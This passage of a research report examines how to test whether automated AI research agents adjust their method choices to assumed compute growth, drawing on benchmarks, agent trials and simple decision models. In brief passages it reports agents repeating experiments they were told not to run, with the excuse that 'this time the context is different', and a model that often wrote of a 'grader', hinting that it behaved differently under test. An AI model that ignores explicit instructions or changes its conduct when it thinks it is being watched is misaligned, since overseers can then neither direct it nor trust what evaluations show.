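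An agent that is told its budget may still use it poorly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to a language model, and additional credit for processors. They could check their spending at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although neither had produced a paper that met its own standard. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

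The agents also rushed their early exploration and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that they did not seem to grasp what the limits meant in practice, especially the time limit. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Two projects are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models. But the agents could see their budget and still used too little of it, so telling an agent about a compute plateau may not be enough to make it plan for one.

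## How to test for dependence on compute growth

A test for dependence on compute growth should vary the compute and check whether an automated AI researcher's advice changes too. No one seems to have published such a test, but many of its parts already exist.

### What counts as a fault

The compute path is the assumed course of available compute over the coming years, such as fourfold growth a year or none. An AI researcher's advice has the fault that matters here if it stays the same when the stated compute path changes, in a case where the right answer changes. Let r(x, p) be the right answer to a choice x under compute path p, and let m(x, p) be the model's answer. The fault occurs between paths p and q when

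r(x, p) ≠ r(x, q) but m(x, p) = m(x, q)

Suppose a developer has to choose now, for a run four years away, between the invented trick that halves training cost and the simpler method that overtakes it at about a hundred times today's compute. If the developer's compute quadruples every year, it will have 256 times as much by then and should choose the simpler method, but if its compute stays flat, it should choose the trick. A model that recommends the same option in both cases fails to adjust its advice to compute growth, even if it recommends the trick, which would be the right choice on a plateau.

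A test should include some choices that have the same right answer on every compute path. For example, neural networks recognize objects better than hand-designed edge detectors whether or not compute grows, so a model that chooses neural networks in both cases is correct. Without such choices, a model could get a perfect score by switching its answer whenever the compute path changed.

A model may also favor a simpler, more scalable method because it expects compute to keep growing, which is reasonable if it hasn't been told otherwise. To check for this, a tester can ask the model for its compute forecast along with its recommendation. If the model predicts fourfold growth and recommends the simpler method, its advice follows from its forecast. If it still recommends that method when it predicts no growth or the prompt rules growth out, it has failed to take the compute forecast into account.

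The model might also allow for some compute growth despite the prompt, because four years of flat compute would be surprising after the growth of recent years. The prompt can make the plateau more believable by giving a cause, such as a contract that fixes the developer's hardware for four years. The tester should then ask how much compute the future run will have. If the model gives the wrong amount, it has misread the question or rejected the premise. A wrong method shows dependence on compute growth only when the model gives the right amount.

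### The same choice under different compute paths

The most direct test puts one choice to the model several times and changes a single sentence. For the choice above, the sentence could state that:

- the developer's training compute will quadruple every year;
- its training compute will stay at today's level;
- its office space will quadruple every year;
- its office space will stay at today's level.

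The sentences about office space are a control. Language models sometimes change their answers when irrelevant wording changes, or when they answer the same question twice, and the control measures how often this happens. The tester should also swap the order of the two methods, since some models favor whichever comes first.

Suppose a test includes 100 choices whose right answer depends on compute growth. The model changes its answer in 60 of them when the sentence about compute changes, and in 15 when the sentence about office space changes. Ten choices are in both groups, so the model changes 50 answers only for compute and five only for office space. The difference between the two rates is 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. The model clearly responds to the compute path, but it has the fault in the 40 choices where its answer stayed the same. Some of the 60 changes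 may also have been in the wrong direction, so the tester should count how often both answers were right.

The questions can include the numbers, such as the compute at which the two methods tie. The right answer then follows from the crossover formula, and a model that gets it wrong either can't do the calculation or fails to recognize that it applies. The questions can instead describe the methods in words, as a colleague would, without pointing out that compute growth matters. This is closer to real use, but the tester can score the answers only if someone has measured the methods at several scales.

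The sentence saying that compute will stay flat is itself a hint, because a researcher asking for advice on optimizers would rarely include it. A model that notices it may guess what the tester wants. A model that passes can use the compute path when someone points to it, but may not do so unprompted. One remedy is to put the same fact in a long briefing, perhaps as a row in a budget table, and compare the results. Both versions should omit terms like "plateau" and "bitter lesson". The model's explanations are also not enough evidence. The vision-transformer agent in Dublin repeatedly wrote that it should change course and then did not.

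Records of real research would make the questions less artificial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares Claude models with the company's researchers at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

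Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The judge was also a version of the model it was judging. The comparison is therefore better evidence that newer models are improving than that they have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

A tester could adapt this method by changing the compute budget in a session's record and checking whether the model proposes a different next step. The judge would be less useful here, because it has only the results that the researchers got with their actual compute budget.

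With enough of a model's choices, a tester could also estimate what drives its preferences. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) scored research proposals on six criteria, including generality, parsimony and algorithmic complexity, and used 15 comparisons per person to estimate how much weight quantum-algorithm researchers gave each criterion. A tester could do the same for an AI model under two compute paths, to see whether it gives less weight to generality when compute is flat. A model can answer thousands of questions, so its preferences should be easier to estimate than a person's.

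### Predictions against measured winners

A model can change its answer when the compute path changes and still be wrong about which method is better. To check this, the tester needs pairs of methods trained with the same fixed compute, and scores the model on how often it picks the method that did better. A model that has learned the preference for scale should pick the more scalable method too often.

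The best starting point is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers. Each pair had at least three benchmarks, and the idea that did better on most of them counted as the winner. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, combined it with a tool for finding related papers, and tested the system on 1,585 newer pairs that people had checked. To get credit for a pair, the system had to choose the same idea regardless of which was presented first.

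The trained system was right 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly higher. Random guessing would average 50%. On 45 pairs from language processing, the trained system scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. On unpublished ideas, it got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%), but that sample is too small to rule out guessing.

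The study's checks for shortcuts are its most useful part for testing growth dependence. The researchers grouped the test pairs by a feature that might mislead the system, then compared its accuracy across the groups. The system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. It had a slight bias toward ideas with longer descriptions. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas.

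They also asked a language model to suggest features that distinguished small samples of the ideas the system preferred from samples of those it rejected. Of the 500 suggested features, 289 were neither too strongly nor too weakly linked to winning. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The researchers flagged 34 features for which accuracy in the second case fell below 62%.

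The flagged features included greater complexity and specialization. In one comparison, the system was right 80.6% of the time when the winning idea was more tailored to a particular problem, and 62.0% when the losing idea was. If anything, this system leans away from simple, general methods. Some of the difference may be justified, because specialized ideas that fail are harder to recognize.

A test for a preference for scalable methods would work the same way. The tester would split the pairs by whether the more scalable method won at the fixed budget. A model with this preference would do much better on the pairs where that method won.

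The existing pairs are not ideal for this check. Wen, Si and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper to reduce differences in the setup, but the two ideas may still have been tested with different amounts of compute. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, as happened with several optimizers. Benchmarks that tune every method separately at several model sizes suit this check better, because they also provide the right answers for different amounts of compute. Few exist, so a tester would probably have to run new comparisons.

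Another problem is contamination, where the answers are already in a model's training data. Wen, Si and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and their search tool could retrieve only earlier papers. Newer models may have been trained on the papers behind these pairs, so unpublished results would be a safer test. Asking a model whether it remembers a result can reveal contamination but can't rule it out.

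Search tools can add their own bias. When GPT-4.1 received only the abstracts of related papers, its accuracy on 600 pairs fell from 42.0% to 38.8%, and it became biased toward older ideas. Summaries of the full papers raised its accuracy to 53.0% and reduced the bias. A laboratory should therefore test its automated researcher with the search tool it will use.

Other tests of research judgment don't check a model's choices against experimental results. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores models by how often they agree with experienced AI safety researchers about research proposals, because the quality of a proposal is hard to verify. Fan and colleagues note that earlier work measured research taste by citations. Both approaches could reward a model for sharing researchers' assumptions about compute, so neither is well suited to detecting dependence on compute growth.

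### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a tester compares 200 pairs of methods at the same fixed compute, and the more scalable method wins exactly half of them. A model picks the scalable method in 148 pairs, or 74%. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.74 · 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.061

or about 6 percentage points. The range is therefore roughly 68% to 80%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the 24-point excess over 50%.

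The margin would be wider if some of the pairs were closely related. If the pairs came in groups of five and the model's choices within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 10.5 points, and the excess would still be clear.

The model chose the scalable method 48 more times than that method won, so it made at least 48 mistakes. Its accuracy can't exceed 76%, but it could be much lower. The table shows two models that both choose the scalable method 74% of the time.

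| Model | Times it chose the scalable method when that method won (100 pairs) | Times it chose the scalable method when that method lost (100 pairs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 52 | 72% |
| B | 74 | 74 | 50% |

Model A is good at identifying which methods work but favors scalable ones too much. Model B's choices are unrelated to the results.

A tester can't tell from the excess why a model prefers scalable methods. They may be more familiar to it, or their descriptions may be clearer. Repeating the checks for recency, length and famous names would help rule out some of these explanations. The tester's measurements could also be wrong. If the scalable methods were poorly tuned and would have won 60% of the pairs with better settings, the true excess would be 14 points.

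The excess also doesn't prove that the fault exists, because the tester has used only one compute path. Suppose the tester also measures the same pairs at a much larger scale, and the scalable method wins 75% of them. The tester then asks the models to choose for a developer that will reach that scale.

| Model | Chooses the scalable method when compute is flat (right answer in 50% of pairs) | Chooses the scalable method when compute grows (right answer in 75% of pairs) |
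|---|---|---|
| C | 74% | 75% |
| D | 74% | 98% |

Model C's recommendations hardly change with the compute path. Testing it only under compute growth would miss this bias, because there it chooses the scalable method about as often as it should. Model D's recommendations do change, but it overrates scalable methods by about the same amount on both paths. A laboratory might correct Model D by telling it to demand stronger evidence for scalable methods, but the same instruction would make Model C's advice worse when compute is growing.

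### Choices under a real budget

An agent may give good advice when asked and then ignore that advice in its own work. To find out whether it does, a tester has to give the agent real compute and record what it tries.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on a fixed budget. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight AI research tasks and limited each run to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so performance depended less on the tested model's programming skill. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

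Each model was scored by its compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of compute and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

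The best models can therefore use a fixed budget very efficiently, at least on tasks of this size. But *TasteVal* does not test dependence on compute growth, because a run's score depends only on what the model achieves within its 40 hours. The tasks also give quick, reliable feedback, so a model can correct a bad assumption before it does much damage. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

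The study also offers a way to classify what agents try. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions into four groups:

- *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings.
- *Composed* submissions combined published components in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions changed the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* submissions included a component that did not exist in the literature.

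None of the models' submissions counted as invented. Most submissions were tuned in the least efficient runs and composed in runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5. Of the human submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A tester could compare these shares between agents that expect more compute and agents that don't. But the categories don't capture how a method scales, so the tester would also have to label each submission for that.

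Small gains are hard to interpret because an agent may adopt a trick that doesn't work. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that adopts many small tricks might seem free of the scaling-era habit of discounting them when it is only mistaking noise for progress.

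METR saw this happen in July 2026, when it tested six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents started from the contest's 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for model calls and processor time. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress along the way, but when METR repeated the runs, their final programs were no faster than the starting point. The improvements that held up were about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

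Trying many variants makes false gains more likely. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which were different combinations of a few settings. If all 650 had been useless and each had been tested once, the best would still have looked better than the starting point by about three times the typical random variation. METR therefore did at least 40 more runs of every solution that appeared to make progress.

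METR summarized each agent's results as an expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that amount. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, assuming that each 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labor. If each 1% takes $1,000 instead, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it takes $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

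The agents in this test did not neglect small tricks. The contest's maintainer described their changes as mostly adjusting settings, and judged some too closely fitted to the contest's exact target to be acceptable. This is mild evidence against the idea that agents discount small tricks in every task. But the task gave them a fixed target, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that waiting for more compute wouldn't help.

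Contamination also affects this kind of test. METR started some agents from the contest's 12th record but left those results out because the models seemed to know about the later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. GPT-5.5 used methods very similar to three later records without mentioning them, so METR could not tell whether the model had remembered them. An agent that remembers which tricks won can adopt them without judging whether they suit its compute budget.

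A test for dependence on compute growth needs a later stage whose budget the tester can vary. For example, each agent could spend 2.5 processor-hours exploring a problem and then choose one method for a final run. Before the agents start, the tester would tell half of them that the final run will get another 2.5 processor-hours, and the other half that it will get 40, a sixteenfold increase that matches two years of fourfold annual growth. Afterward, the tester would run all the main candidate methods at both budgets to find out which method was the best choice at each.

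The agents have to know their budget in advance, so a tester can't simply stop long runs early. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results as though each run had ended sooner, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the models had planned for 40 hours, so this does not show what they would have done with less time. The tester would also need tasks whose best method differs between the two budgets, and finding them would take some trial runs.

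The agent's workflow should be the same in both groups. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate a workflow from the rest of the system. It compares six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, giving them all the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and system for running experiments. It also records 12 measures of behavior, including how far an agent moved from the original code and how much of its improvement came in the second half of the run. A tester could keep the model and workflow fixed, change only the promised budget, and use these measures to see whether the agent's behavior changes.

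Zou, Lam and colleagues gave each agent a budget of 100 experiments, however much compute each one took, so an agent could use larger models without using up more of its budget. A test about compute should set the budget in processor time instead.

The fault also might not show in final scores. In *FML-bench*, an agent that kept only changes that immediately improved the result, as the Dublin agent did, performed almost as well as the best agent, which used a much more elaborate search. This rule could hurt performance more on tasks with a larger final run.

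An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently, perhaps by attending more closely to the stated budget than it would in ordinary work. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed 16 runs by Fable 5.1 and found that it discussed a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of them. They found no such remarks in 16 runs by GPT-6 Astra, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Predictions can supplement these observations. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the *TasteVal* runs. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating a run's last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow. They report only the size of the errors, but the direction would be more useful here, because a model with the preference for scale should overestimate how well scalable methods will do within the fixed budget.

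### Models trained on text from different periods

The tests so far could show that a model has the fault, but not where it came from. If models pick it up from text written while compute was growing fast, models trained only on earlier text should have it less often.

Telling a current model to answer as if it were 2013 probably wouldn't work, though it would be much easier than training a new one. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. The models still did much better on events covered by their training data than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

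The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the explanations did not refer to later events, yet these models had the largest remaining gaps. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also reports that an instruction of this kind doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. These findings are about facts, not research preferences, but they are a reason to be cautious about any test that tells a model to imagine flat compute. The model's explanation may assume flat compute while its choice still reflects what it learned about growth.

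The comparison therefore requires models that were not trained on the later text. The most suitable are the 12 models in *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each was trained from scratch using only web pages collected by that year, and has 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of training data. The earliest model's data ends six years before Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*.

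Other series include TiMaGPT, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, both listed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Some larger models aren't useful here because their cutoffs predate machine learning research. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text from before 1913, and the 13-billion-parameter model Talkie uses text from before 1930.

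The *DatedGPT* models have a serious weakness, which is that they know very little. The ones with published results score 23% to 24% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. They are unlikely to give sensible advice about training methods. A tester might still detect a preference by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to two short answers:

S = log P(scalable method) − log P(specialized method)

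A higher S means a stronger preference for the scalable method. The effect of the compute path is then

D = S(growing compute) − S(flat compute)

If models learned from later text to favor scale regardless of compute, S under flat compute should be higher in models with later training cutoffs, while D should stay small or shrink. If they instead learned from that text when scale helps, D should grow with later cutoffs.

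Scoring probabilities may suit these models better than asking them for written advice. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best on questions about the past when scored by the likelihood they assigned to the answers. They did much worse than commercial models when they had to write answers.

Small models can also reveal small effects if there are enough questions. Yan, Tang and colleagues asked their models to judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's stock. They could measure the advantage of models that had seen text written after the headline, even though the models were weak by current standards. A test of research preferences would probably need thousands of questions too, and the models would have to understand them at least slightly.

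The dates need checking because Yan, Tang and colleagues sorted web pages by when they were collected, so a page in the 2015 set may date from the 1990s. This keeps later text out of the early models but leaves much old text in the later ones, which would make the difference between years look smaller. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) suggests estimating a model's effective date from the year at which it switches between past and future verb forms. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the stated end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years.

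Later knowledge can also enter when developers train a model to follow instructions, because current models write many of the example answers. To prevent this, Yan, Tang and colleagues built separate examples for each year and limited the answers to words from a source document of that year and a list of common function words.

Even if the training text were dated perfectly, a difference between the 2013 and 2024 models would not prove that compute growth caused it. The later text contains more machine-learning research, different methods and more evidence about which ones work. The 2024 model could favor scalable methods more strongly because it was trained on more research and evidence.

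A controlled experiment would separate these explanations better. Researchers could train two models on the same text up to the same year, but in one version add a sentence to every machine-learning paper stating how much compute had grown since the older method appeared. If only the model trained on the added sentences adjusted its advice to the compute path, the missing information would be a cause of the fault. Training a model the size of those in *DatedGPT* takes about 2,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, so a university laboratory could afford the experiment, although models that small might fail to learn the rule from either version of the text.

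## Choosing methods when the future of compute is uncertain

An AI researcher that passed all of these tests would still need to know which compute path to plan for, and nobody can forecast that with confidence. Compute could keep growing for another decade or slow down within a few years. It could stop growing for one company or country while still growing for rivals, or pause for two years and then resume.

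Reversing the scaling-era rules for an automated researcher would be a mistake on any of these paths. Even on a plateau, much of the rules' advice would still hold, such as doubting reported gains and tuning settings on small models. If compute kept growing, a researcher following the reversed rules would also fill a developer's models with tricks that soon stopped helping. The forecast matters mainly when choosing between a method that is better now and one that should be better later.

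### A choice over five years

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer must choose between two incompatible methods for the next five years, a trick that helps now and a method that scales. The trick has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 over the standard recipe today, but its gain shrinks in proportion to C^-0.3, where C is compute. The developer drops the trick when it stops helping. The scalable method starts out equal to the standard recipe, and its gain grows in proportion to C^0.1.

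To compare the methods, add up the natural logarithm of the gain over the five years:

V = ∫₀⁵ ln f(t) dt

A year with a gain of 2 adds 0.69 to the total, and a year with no gain adds nothing. With fourfold annual growth, the logarithm of the trick's gain falls from 0.69 to zero in 1.67 years, so its total is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.69 × 1.67 = 0.58. The logarithm of the scalable method's gain rises from zero to 0.69 over the full five years, for a total of 1.73.

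| Compute path | Trick | Scalable method |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold annual growth | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Flat | 3.47 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a plateau, the trick has the higher expected total when

3.47p + 0.58(1 − p) > 1.73(1 − p)

which means that p is above 25%. The threshold is well below half because the two possible mistakes are not equally costly. Choosing the trick when compute grows loses 1.16, while choosing the scalable method on a plateau loses three times as much.

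### How the threshold moves

The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Probability of a plateau above which the trick is the better bet |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Without a plateau, compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 7% |
| Without a plateau, compute doubles each year | 0% (the trick wins on both paths) |
| The scalable method's exponent is 0.05 | 8% |
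| The scalable method's exponent is 0.2 | 45% |
| The trick starts with a gain of 1.5 | 43% |
| The trick's gain shrinks with an exponent of 0.1 | 0% (the methods tie if compute grows) |
| The choice lasts three years | 2% |
| The choice lasts ten years | 48% |
| Only the gain at the end of year five counts | 50% |

A slowdown is more likely than a full plateau, so the rows on slower growth may matter most. The trick is better if compute grows less than about 2.2-fold a year. A developer that expects growth below that rate has reason to reconsider its preference for scale, even if it doesn't expect a plateau.

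The scaling exponents matter about as much as the compute forecast, and researchers often know them poorly. For example, researchers still disagree about whether the Muon optimizer's advantage shrinks with scale. When choosing between two methods, measuring both at one more model size might improve the decision more than a better compute forecast would.

A plateau also favors the trick only if it starts within about a year and a half. If compute quadruples annually for two years and then stops growing, the trick has already lost its advantage, and the scalable method wins by 1.11 to 0.58. If compute is instead flat for two years and then quadruples annually for three, the trick wins by 1.96 to 0.62, although the developer should be ready to switch methods once growth resumes.

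When compute stops growing for only some developers, each should choose methods based on how its own compute is likely to change. A developer with flat compute gets more from the trick whatever its rivals do, though a twofold gain would do little to close the gap with a rival that has 1,024 times as much compute after five years of fourfold annual growth. The developer might do better to seek more compute, for example by renting it. Developing a scalable method in advance is also less valuable because the developer may be able to copy a rival's later.

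### When to develop both

If the two methods are compatible, the developer can use both. Their gains multiply, for a total of 2.31 with fourfold growth and 3.47 on a plateau, minus any overlap.

Developing both methods can also make sense when they are incompatible. With fourfold growth, the developer would use the trick for 15 months, until the scalable method overtook it, and then switch. The total would be 2.17, higher than for either method alone. On a plateau, the developer would keep the trick and get the full 3.47.

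Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute the second method takes. If it takes 10% of the developer's compute throughout the five years, the loss in the same units is −5 ln 0.9, or 0.53. Developing both is then the best choice if the probability of a plateau is between about 3% and 67%. If the second method takes 20%, that range narrows to between 23% and 30%, and if it takes more than about 21%, developing both is never the best choice. So a developer should develop both methods if it can maintain the second with little compute, perhaps through occasional small runs, and should otherwise commit to one.

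### Recording the conditions behind a finding

A developer can revise a choice sensibly only if it knows why it made that choice. In Safdar and Saadeldin's vision-transformer study, the agent carried old settings over to a larger model and a new dataset. They then proposed recording the model size, dataset, training length and type of data augmentation with every finding the agent accepts. They offer this as a hypothesis to test because it is based on a single run.

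To be useful on a plateau, the record would also have to include rejected ideas and how researchers expected compute to grow when they rejected them. An entry might read: "Saved 15% of compute at 6 billion parameters. Rejected because the gain was shrinking and we expected to reach 100 billion." If compute stopped growing, an agent could search for such entries and reconsider the ideas, which it couldn't do if the entries only read "rejected".

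Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that detailed records help. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, they collected 2,653 experiments from nine setups and asked a language model to predict the results of new ones. Each record described the setup, the change and the result. Giving the model records from the same setup raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five pretraining setups, records from the other four raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. When the model chose three of 16 experiments to run, records from other setups also roughly halved the average gain it lost by not choosing the best one.

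Past results can mislead when the conditions differ. In one example, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model predicted the harm almost exactly from the description of the setup, even without records of past results.

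The study compared having records with having none, so it doesn't show how much the recorded conditions contributed. Its pretraining setups also used models with only about 100 to 190 million parameters, so the study didn't test whether records remain useful after a large change in compute.

Sharing findings along with their conditions doesn't always help. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents write faster code for graphics processors. The agents shared each finding with its source, the conditions they had tested and the remaining uncertainty. Teams that shared findings produced faster code than agents working independently in five of seven cases, but their code took 31% and 13% longer to run in the other two. Teams whose agents also had specialized roles did best in all seven. The researchers did not separately test the effect of recording conditions or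 repeat the runs to measure random variation.

Agents also need to tell old findings from current ones. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that similarity-based memory search gives outdated and current facts nearly identical scores, and recommends explicitly marking facts that newer ones have replaced. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), warns that one wrong finding can steer dozens of later experiments, and that the research systems it examined had not been shown to be able to undo the damage. Marking old findings about scale as replaced could be a mistake, because a result that holds only while models are growing would become useful again if growth resumed. The record should therefore say when each finding applies.

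### Re-testing the most important findings

Safdar and Saadeldin also propose automatically retesting the most important earlier findings whenever the model size, data or training budget changes. They did not test this proposal.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar precaution at Amazon, where agents ran more than 220 experiments on two book-recommendation systems. In the system that needed less compute, the team re-tested each early design decision on a larger dataset before keeping it for later phases. This guarded against keeping changes that helped only in small trials, but the team did not measure what would have happened without it.

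The same agents also repeated too many tests. They tried training for 100 passes over the data at least six times, although they had been instructed not to try it again because it caused overfitting. They justified repeated tests by reasoning that "this time the context is different". Only about 65% of the cheaper system's 150-plus experiments were productive, partly because of repeated tests. In the other system, where an experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors and cost about 760 times as much, Chandran and colleagues counted roughly five experiments wasted on repeating known failures.

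A general instruction to re-test when conditions change would give such agents another excuse. It would be safer for software to trigger the test when a recorded quantity changes by a set amount, such as a doubling of model size.

Re-testing everything would also use too much compute. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a finding no longer holds, and that correcting it would save 5% of the compute for the next large run. The expected saving is 1% of a run, so a test should use no more than that. Re-testing 50 findings at 1% each would take half a run. On a plateau, with four runs of the same size ahead, a test could use up to 4% of one run and still break even.

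The start of a plateau would not trigger these tests, because at first only the forecast would change, not the model size or the budget. A developer would therefore need a separate rule for reopening ideas when the expected growth rate falls. It would start with the ideas that researchers rejected for their poor results at larger sizes, and those that had already worked at the current size could wait.

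### Asking for advice on a stated compute path

The easiest correction is to tell the AI researcher how much compute to expect. A developer could ask for separate recommendations for compute that quadruples every year, grows 2.5-fold a year, or stays flat. It could also ask for the growth rate at which the recommendation changes. In the five-year example, that rate is about 2.2-fold a year, which the developer can compare with the growth it expects from the chips it has ordered.

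There seems to be no published test of whether this improves research advice. The closest evidence is about agents with short-term budgets. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, built a system that adjusts its search to the remaining budget. It chooses among research plans with probabilities proportional to

Q^(1/r)

where Q is the average score of a plan and its descendants, r is the share of the budget that remains, and the exponent is at most 10. If two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the system picks the better one 57% of the time at the start and 95% of the time when a tenth of the budget is left. The evidence about the branches is the same, but there is less time to benefit from exploring.

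On 12 AI research tasks, the system's average score was 10.3% higher than that of an agent that always built on its current best result, and it made about half as many attempts. It also did better than versions that ignored the remaining budget. But the budget counted only the tokens the agents used, not processor time, so the results are little evidence of how to plan for years of growing or flat compute.

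Yu and colleagues put the adjustment in the search software and give the agent that runs the experiments no instructions about the overall budget. A developer could treat the compute path the same way, with software that calculates each method's expected gain at the planned model size. This may be more reliable than prompting the agent, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made poor use of a budget they could see. The training environment *RSIGym* (2026) would make the two approaches easier to compare, because researchers can change an agent's budget without changing the rest of the task.

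### Reserving experiments for rejected ideas

A developer can also set aside some experiment compute for ideas that its usual rules reject. Safdar and Saadeldin similarly suggest requiring an agent to regularly try a mechanism it has never used, however unlikely it seems to work.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Fork-and-Flush* that forced exploration can help. They found that separate runs of the same agent often got stuck at different scores, apparently because each kept refining its early ideas. Their method splits the agent into four copies at the start, a third of the way through the budget and again at two-thirds. Each time, the copies explore separately with about 6% of the budget each, and the best one continues. In the last two rounds, the copies keep the files but lose the conversation history.

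Over 13 research and engineering tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same total budget, a single uninterrupted run scored 0.47, and the best of four shorter runs scored 0.54. More than half of the budget went to copies that the method later discarded, so a large reserve can be worthwhile.

But although the method helps an agent escape its own habits, it may not help with the habits of its field, because all the copies come from the same model and may share its assumptions about compute. The method also keeps only the highest-scoring copy, so it discards ideas that start out worse, as the Dublin agent's rule did.

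Other evidence suggests that exploring more does not by itself help. In 324 runs, Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result. They then built an agent that made immediate improvements until progress stalled, then explored several directions at once. It averaged 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the six other agents. A developer could likewise keep its reserve small while its usual methods are working and enlarge it when they stall.

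Small pilot experiments can help researchers get more from a compute reserve. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose which of an agent's proposals to run, which raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the models run small pilots before choosing raised it to 0.729. Pilots can still miss gains that appear only at larger sizes.

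Part of the reserve should go to testing a random sample of rejected ideas, to check whether the rules are still right. If 5% of rejected ideas would work, ten trials have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and 40 trials have an 87% chance. A developer with little experiment compute would be slow to learn whether its rules need changing. It should run these trials at or near the size of the models it plans to train, since trials at a very different size would test whether the ideas work at that size instead.

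### Training on results from fixed budgets

The most ambitious correction is to train the AI researcher's judgment on experiments whose compute is known. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose model shapes, training settings and data mixtures. They trained it on the results of low-compute experiments, labeled with details such as model size and the number of training tokens, and tested it on higher-compute experiments with up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens.

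The researchers measured how far the model's choices fell short of the best known ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduced this shortfall from 0.247 to 0.035. The trained model did not simply copy the settings that had worked best in small runs, a method that did worse when the researchers tried it. For a model with 536 million parameters, it had chosen the highest available learning rate, 0.0055, before training. After training, it reasoned that larger models need lower rates and chose 0.00195, which gave a slightly better result.

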